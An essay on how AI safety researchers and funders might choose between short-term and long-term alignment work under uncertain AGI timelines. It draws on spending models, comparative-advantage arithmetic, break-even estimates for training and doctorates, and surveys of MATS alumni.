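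Alignment may take decades to mature even without such a gap. In a discussion of another post by Soares, one commenter argued that demanding new fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of any group that had sped this up. The commenter thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old. These are only impressions, and AI may change how quickly fields develop. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a large group of newcomers could build a mature theory quickly.

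Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that could move on to other problems if AI arrives late. Its members would know how to do research and would care about alignment. They might not know any agent foundations, but a few experienced theorists could teach them. Eight such theorists are less than 1% of a field of 1,100, so the field can keep that expertise while almost everyone else works on something more urgent.

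### Models of when to spend money

Funders face a similar choice between acting now and waiting, and some have modelled it in detail. In Michael Dickens's model, donors start with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on AI safety research and invest the rest. If they haven't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. If they have, they benefit from whatever money is left, and each doubling of that money is worth the same amount to them. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe.

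Dickens found that donors should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and spend fastest around the median date for its arrival. With a median of 2050, which he took from surveys, spending peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hadn't arrived. With a median a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

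Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model is more detailed. In it, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year, the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades faster and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The chance of success is a logistic function of research and influence together.

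The table gives roughly how much of its capital the funder should spend each year until 2030, given their best guesses for the other inputs. The last column gives ranges because the results they reported are slightly inconsistent.

| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If safety is of medium difficulty | If safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
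| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year. When they let nearly all the inputs vary at once, the best constant rate was 4–6%.

In their model, saving for a late arrival was rarely the best choice when AGI was likely to arrive soon. The exceptions were cases where success was unlikely but a few decades of preparation would make it much more likely, other catastrophes were unlikely to happen first, and influence either mattered relatively little or would not become much more expensive. This argument for saving resembles the case for favoring long timelines on the logistic success curve and needs similarly specific assumptions.

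One reader who had studied the same problem objected that no single funder controls all the money. If one donor pays for urgent work, another may respond by saving more, leaving total spending almost unchanged. Cook agreed that this was a fair objection, but thought one big funder was a reasonable approximation because donors in this area share a goal. The reader also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. Cook replied that the mistake the reader had highlighted, which concerned spending after a warning that AGI was imminent, didn't affect the main results, since they assumed no such spending.

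Neither model's percentages are much use today. A median of 2050 is far later than most forecasts now under debate, and even Cook and Corlouer's shortest median was eight years away at the time. They also counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune as available money. It made up more than half of their total for effective altruism, and it disappeared when his company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they wrote. The models' shared conclusion that shorter timelines call for faster spending is more useful today, because it doesn't depend on any particular date.

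### From money to research labour

Donors who wait keep their money, usually with interest, but researchers who wait lose those years of work unless they spend them on something that makes later work more productive. When a commenter asked Dickens about this, he suggested treating recruitment and training as the equivalent of investment. He tried a version of the model in which the field had about 1% of the labour it needed, capacity-building returned 20% a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050. In that version, the best plan was to do nothing but capacity-building until 2050. He wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, and few people would now plan to begin research in 2050, but the example shows how strongly high returns on training can favour delay.

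The same reasoning applies to one person's education. In discussing whether to take a master's degree, *Timelines to what* cites Greenblatt's rough view of how "decision importance" is spread over time. He put about 15% of it before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On this view, someone who spent 2027 and 2028 studying would miss at most 15% of the total. If her work did good in proportion to these figures, the degree would make up for the lost time if it made her later work about 18% better. The improvement would have to be larger if her work had extra leverage when AI arrives early, as Greenblatt believes.

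Neither spending model resolves the question about serial depth. Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which excludes programmes with a minimum length. Cook and Corlouer represented serial research by making it more expensive as it accumulated, and were surprised to find that this made faster spending optimal. But their funder could still buy progress at any time by paying enough, whereas a programme that needs fifteen consecutive years can't start in 2040 and finish by 2045, however much money it gets.

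The objection about other donors also applies to researchers. A planner in charge of Soares's 500 people could assign four to the 25-year problems and the other 496 to urgent work. Without a planner, each of the 500 might correctly calculate that her own slow project could wait another two years, and nobody would start.

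## Which researchers should bet on which timelines

Few real people are equally good at quick experiments and slow theory, as the researcher with two offers is. Two colleagues who agree on when AI will arrive can therefore be right to choose different work, because one of them would have to give up much more to do slow work. This difference also helps settle who should start the slow projects when no planner assigns them.

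### Two people with the same odds

An experienced engineer at a leading AI company and a first-year doctoral student in mathematics might both put 60% on AI arriving in 2030 and 40% on 2045. In this simplified example, fast work does good only if AI arrives in 2030, and slow work only if it arrives in 2045. The scores are invented.

| | Good done by fast work if AI arrives in 2030 | Good done by slow work if AI arrives in 2045 | Expected good, fast work | Expected good, slow work |
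|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Student | 5 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The engineer is better at both kinds of work. If he does fast work and she does slow work, they do 16 units of good between them. They do 15 if both do fast work, 10 if both do slow work, and 9 if he does slow work and she does fast work.

The student has a comparative advantage in slow work, which means that she gives up less fast work for each unit of it than he would. She gives up 3 units of fast work to do 4 of slow work, or 0.75 per unit. He would give up 12 to do 6, or 2 per unit.

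The odds at which a person should change sides depend on a single ratio. Let r be the good that her slow work does if AI arrives late, divided by the good that her fast work does if AI arrives early. She should choose fast work once the probability of early arrival is above

r ÷ (1 + r)

The threshold is 43% for the engineer, whose r is 0.75, and 67% for the student, whose r is 2. If both put the probability of early arrival between those figures, the engineer should choose fast work and the student slow work. A theorist whose slow work would do ten times as much good as her fast work should stay with the slow work until she puts the probability of early arrival at 91%.

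Above 67%, fast work has the higher expected value in the table for both of them, but the student may still be the right person to do slow work. Suppose they put 75% on early arrival and someone has to continue the theory work. The student would give up 1.25 units of expected good by doing it, while the engineer would give up 11.25. And if the engineer's team has already run the obvious experiments, the student's fast work might add less than two thirds of the value given in the table, and slow work would then be better for her again.

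*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* turns this comparison into an exercise for newcomers. They write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk, multiply that by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result. The exercise is meant for people who come to expect AGI soon and immediately switch to research that might help quickly, before they have the skills to contribute much to it.

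A strict version of this exercise can miss the plan with the highest expected score. The researcher with two offers would score her two-year project only for 2030 and her fifteen-year programme only for 2045, and would choose the programme. She would never consider the narrower theory with early tools, which has the highest expected score even though it isn't the best plan for either date. The post does suggest blending elements of the plans, and she should score each blend at every date.

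### A young field

Many alignment researchers are closer to the student's position than the engineer's. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers who responded in spring 2024. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Yet 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, so age isn't a reliable guide to influence. AE Studio recruited almost all of them through two online forums, so the sample may be unusually young.

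The field's growth alone means that many of its researchers are new. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the number of people doing technical safety research roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of those working in 2025 had joined within three years. Not all newcomers are fresh graduates. Among applicants to MATS's research fellowship, the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth cohorts, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35% (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*).

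Delaney points out that junior people will have more influence later. The writer who gave the example of the 500 researchers noted in 2023 that older people will have less. An engineer who is 50 now would be 69 in 2045.

### What a year of training has to add

Career capital is anything a person gains from a job or course that makes them more useful later, such as skills, credentials and contacts. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends giving career capital less weight than before, but not ignoring it. He thinks almost everyone should plan over at least five to ten years, because there will probably still be important things to do around the time AGI arrives and afterwards. He says a year of training that made someone 20% more productive would make up for the time it took in roughly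 four or five years.

That is slightly generous. Over exactly five years, a year of training followed by four years at 120% gives 4.8 years' worth of work, so the training would have to add 25% to break even. Someone who doesn't know how long she has can use a yearly chance h that AI arrives and her work stops mattering. If she produces nothing during n years of training, and every year before AI arrives matters equally, she breaks even when the training raises her later output by

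(1 − h)^(−n) − 1

| Yearly chance of AI | Median wait | One year of training | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 11% | 23% | 69% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 25% | 56% | 205% |

Short courses are therefore easy to justify even for a researcher who expects AI soon. A five-year course that produces nothing along the way is hard to justify if she sees a 20% chance of AI arriving each year, because the course would have to triple her output.

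However, years don't all matter equally. The Multiplier essay *Timelines to what* considers a two-year master's in public policy that would make a student 40% more effective from 2029 to the end of 2036. If the important decisions fall when Greenblatt expects, the degree is worth taking, because she misses 15% of what matters and gains 18% (40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036). The essay then allows for leverage by tripling the weight of the years before 2029 and cutting the weight of those after 2036 to a third. With those weights, she would miss 44% and gain only 17%, so the degree is no longer worth taking.

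The conclusion depends heavily on that tripling. If work before 2029 had only 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, the degree would break even. The writer, who will probably not return to an unfinished master's, admits that the essay's multipliers may be totally wrong. They come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

A footnote to the essay distinguishes two ways of betting that AI will arrive late. One is to get a master's degree, which is fairly flexible because it should still be useful if AI hasn't arrived by 2029. The other is to do research aimed at late arrival, which requires guessing what AI development will look like by then. This difference is a good reason to choose general training over a speculative project that could start later. It is a weaker reason to choose training over a programme with twelve years of steps that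 must be done in sequence, because training can't make up for starting such a programme too late.

### Doctorates

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and includes research as well as training. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) compares it to an entry-level research job. If a student does half as much useful research during a five-year doctorate as she would have in a job, she breaks even at half the figure in the table, or 35% at a yearly chance of 10%.

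Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought that personal fit mattered far more than timelines. Even on a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027, a career delayed by six years would have kept about 45% of its value, so the delay would have been worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact. Choosing a path that suits someone can easily make that much difference. A commenter replied that shorter timelines should still raise the fit people require before they start. That reply is stronger now. For the half-productive student, moving from a 10% to a 20% yearly chance raises the break-even figure from 35% to 103%.

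Another reply estimated that a year spent building the safety community now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year spent on it a decade from now, because the community's growth compounds. Lawsen answered that this applies less to research, since a doctorate mostly replaces someone's most junior years of work. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a talented organiser has less reason to do a doctorate than a talented theorist does.

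*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, argues that most academic papers have no effect outside academia. It also argues that students lack the computing power and access to study the most advanced models, and don't hear which problems companies urgently need to solve. They often work alone and may wait months to learn whether an idea was good. The essay adds that machine learning employers care more about skills than degrees.

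Much of this applies less to the student of mathematics. Defining agency takes little computing power, and she wouldn't expect a company to use her definition next year. The post concedes that fundamental research is different, that freedom to pursue your own ideas builds good research judgement, and that a doctorate can fund an extra safety researcher. A safety organisation that turned her down would probably hire someone else who cared about safety, while a university might give her place to someone who didn't. A commenter added that, for people without a doctorate, doing one is the easiest way to get research funding.

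She would still face the isolation, and perhaps an unsuitable supervisor. The writer advises applicants to ask a supervisor's current and former students about the support and freedom they get.

### Advice by career stage

An undergraduate who graduates in mid-2028 will have little time to do research by late 2029. MATS would give her 12 weeks of supervised research and perhaps another six to twelve months of funding, but about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places this summer. She might contribute sooner through operations or communications. Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi in May that these were two of the largest shortages at organisations working on AI risk. Nearly everything an undergraduate can offer will grow with time, so most should probably focus on longer timelines, as Delaney advises school pupils to do. An undergraduate who can already do publishable research on language models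 should look for a job or an internship first.

The doctoral student can write several papers in three years, and some will be useful before she graduates. Lawsen gives the example of Collin Burns, who had published notable alignment research by his second year. The student's judgement about which problems are worth solving should keep improving well beyond those three years, and by the early 2030s she could be supervising others. She should reconsider if her supervisor won't let her work on anything relevant to alignment, or if she proves unusually good at experiments. A student whose best ideas need a lot of computing power has a weaker reason to stay at a university.

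Moving to fast work would usually be a waste for an established theorist. She would compete with younger people who know the tools better, and a field with so few theorists would lose knowledge that is hard to replace. By 2029 she could still produce clear definitions and open problems for AI systems to take up, and teach a few students. Her theory and the number of people who understand it both grow with time. She should change course if her main definitions keep failing on simple cases, or if the probability of early arrival exceeds even her high threshold for leaving slow work.

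The senior engineer can do most of his good in the next three years. He knows his company's training systems, and colleagues will listen when he says a monitor isn't working. His salary and seniority may rise, but his access loses value if other companies take the lead. He would have reason to plan for longer timelines if managers repeatedly ignored his findings, or if he moved to a job without that access. He might then do more good by donating, or by training engineers who will still be working in the 2040s.

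A research manager has to decide for her team as well as herself. With ten people, she could put nine on fast work and let the one with the highest r spend years on theory, a split that none of them could safely arrange alone. Her own skills are useful on either timeline. Lawsen suggests that research leaders may become more effective as a field grows, if most newcomers need direction. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows, so an experienced supervisor is valuable now too. If AI agents replace junior researchers, she could direct far more work before an early deadline, as long as she can tell good results from bad ones.

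### What newcomers can do now

Some people who choose a doctorate say they would have no impact if timelines were short. One commenter on the newcomers' exercise thought such people badly underestimated themselves, especially if they hadn't considered governance or outreach. Another pointed out that a few people had made useful contributions within a year, though most of them already had a background in machine learning.

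In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey, at least several months after finishing and in some cases two years after. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. The respondents were 46% of all the alumni, so even if none of the others were still in the field, the share would be 36%. In a later survey, 22 of the 30 respondents from the winter 2024–25 programme had published something since taking part. Alumni who have done well are more likely to answer such surveys, and MATS chooses its fellows carefully, so these results are weak evidence about the average newcomer.

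AI tools should help juniors with fast work. The mathematics student may have been bad at fast work mainly because she couldn't run large experiments, and AI agents can now do that engineering without human help. If these agents tripled the good her fast work does and left her slow work unchanged, r would fall from 2 to 0.67 and her threshold from 67% to 40%, so at her present odds she should do fast work.

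But AI can also prove theorems, and if it tripled the value of both kinds of work, her choice would stay the same. It would also help the engineer, who might run out of good ideas more slowly than she does. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents did all the engineering but chose poor tests and drew weak conclusions. A junior researcher with no experience of experiments might not notice such mistakes, so the tools may less than triple the value of her experimental work.

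### Skills that lose value

AI could also make a skill obsolete before its benefits make up for the time spent training. Suppose the yearly chance of AI is 10%, and the benefit of training shrinks by 20% a year once the training ends. Every figure in the 10% row of the training table is then 2.8 times as large. One year of training has to add 31% at first, up from 11%, and five unproductive years have to add 194%.

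This counts most against training in tasks that AI does a little better with each release, such as routine programming or long but standard proofs. According to Qureshi, Todd expects skills that complement AI to fare differently. Partial automation often makes a job more valuable, because the person doing it becomes the bottleneck, and the job loses value only when AI can do the rest. For instance, engineers who review AI-written code are busier than before.

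This is a reason for the mathematics student to spend her doctorate learning to choose definitions and check what a proof establishes, and for a junior engineer to learn how experiments go wrong. Neither can count on these skills staying useful until 2045, but they should stay useful for longer than the part of the job that AI already does well.

### Timelines chosen to suit a career

The newcomers' exercise depends on guesses that nobody else will check, and the post warns people not to change their timelines to justify a plan they already prefer. A colleague who doesn't know which plan someone prefers could estimate how much each plan would achieve.

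A small difference in expected impact shouldn't decide which timeline a researcher plans for. One commenter described a person who would have eight times as much impact if AI arrived late, but thought early arrival seven times as likely. If she planned for late arrival, she would spend years acting against what she believed would probably happen, which the commenter thought might be bad for her work. Her expected impact would be only 14% higher than if she planned for early arrival. No one can estimate their own impact that precisely, so she could reasonably pick whichever plan she would carry out better and stick with longer.

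People may also all make the same choice. That commenter also feared that if all the newcomers went off to do doctorates, the community would produce less research now, although this would also reduce the amount of bad research and might attract more academics. People in a crowded San Francisco office could all make the opposite choice if they heard the same alarming forecast. Lawsen doubts that it is sensible to allocate talent by first deciding how many people should do what, but people can see without a central plan that almost nobody is preparing for one of the timelines. If people published which dates their projects were meant for, those with the strongest comparative advantage could fill the gap first, and funders could offer long contracts to anyone willing to do so.

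### When to switch

The student's threshold of 67% is only seven points above her present 60%, and forecasts can move by more than that within a few months. If she changed direction every time her forecast crossed the threshold, she would finish neither kind of work. Switching also takes time. If she needed a year to learn how to run experiments, she would lose one of the three years left before 2030. That would reduce the value of her fast work from 5 to 3.3 and raise the threshold to 75%.

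By late 2028, switching would be of little use, because she would spend the remaining year learning. Her most important review is therefore at the end of 2027. As Lawsen observed, leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so starting one is less risky for her.

The writer who left the German doctorate had planned in advance to reconsider it. When the time came, the writer was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work's impact. Having planned the review made it easier to quit. The student could look at new evidence about timelines every six months and decide at the end of each academic year whether to continue, since stopping then would interrupt the fewest proofs.

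She should write down in advance what would change her mind. One sign of early arrival would be AI agents doing the open-ended research Kirgis and colleagues tested well enough that the original authors accept the results. Another big speedup on well-specified tests would be weaker evidence. Evidence about her own work matters as much. If other theorists have found no use for her definitions after two years, her estimate of 10 units for her slow work was probably too high. If twenty new theorists joined the subject, she would be easier to replace.

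The engineer, whose threshold is 43%, would need to become much less confident of early arrival before slow work looked better. A drop in the value of his fast work is more likely to make him switch, so he could check once a year whether his findings had changed any of the company's decisions.

Some plans produce very little of this evidence. A commenter on the newcomers' exercise pointed out that a person who acts as if certain of one date learns little about the other dates, or about how useful she would be if one of them were right. The student could spend one month a year on a small experiment with current models. If she is better at it than she expected, her r is lower than she thought, and she will learn this while she can still act on it.

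People should also not expect their timelines to move in a particular direction. One commenter noticed that people's forecasts kept getting shorter, and advised newcomers to allow for this in their plans. If the student expects that next year she will put 70% on early arrival, she should put 70% on it today. That is already above her original threshold, so she should spend the next few months learning to run experiments.
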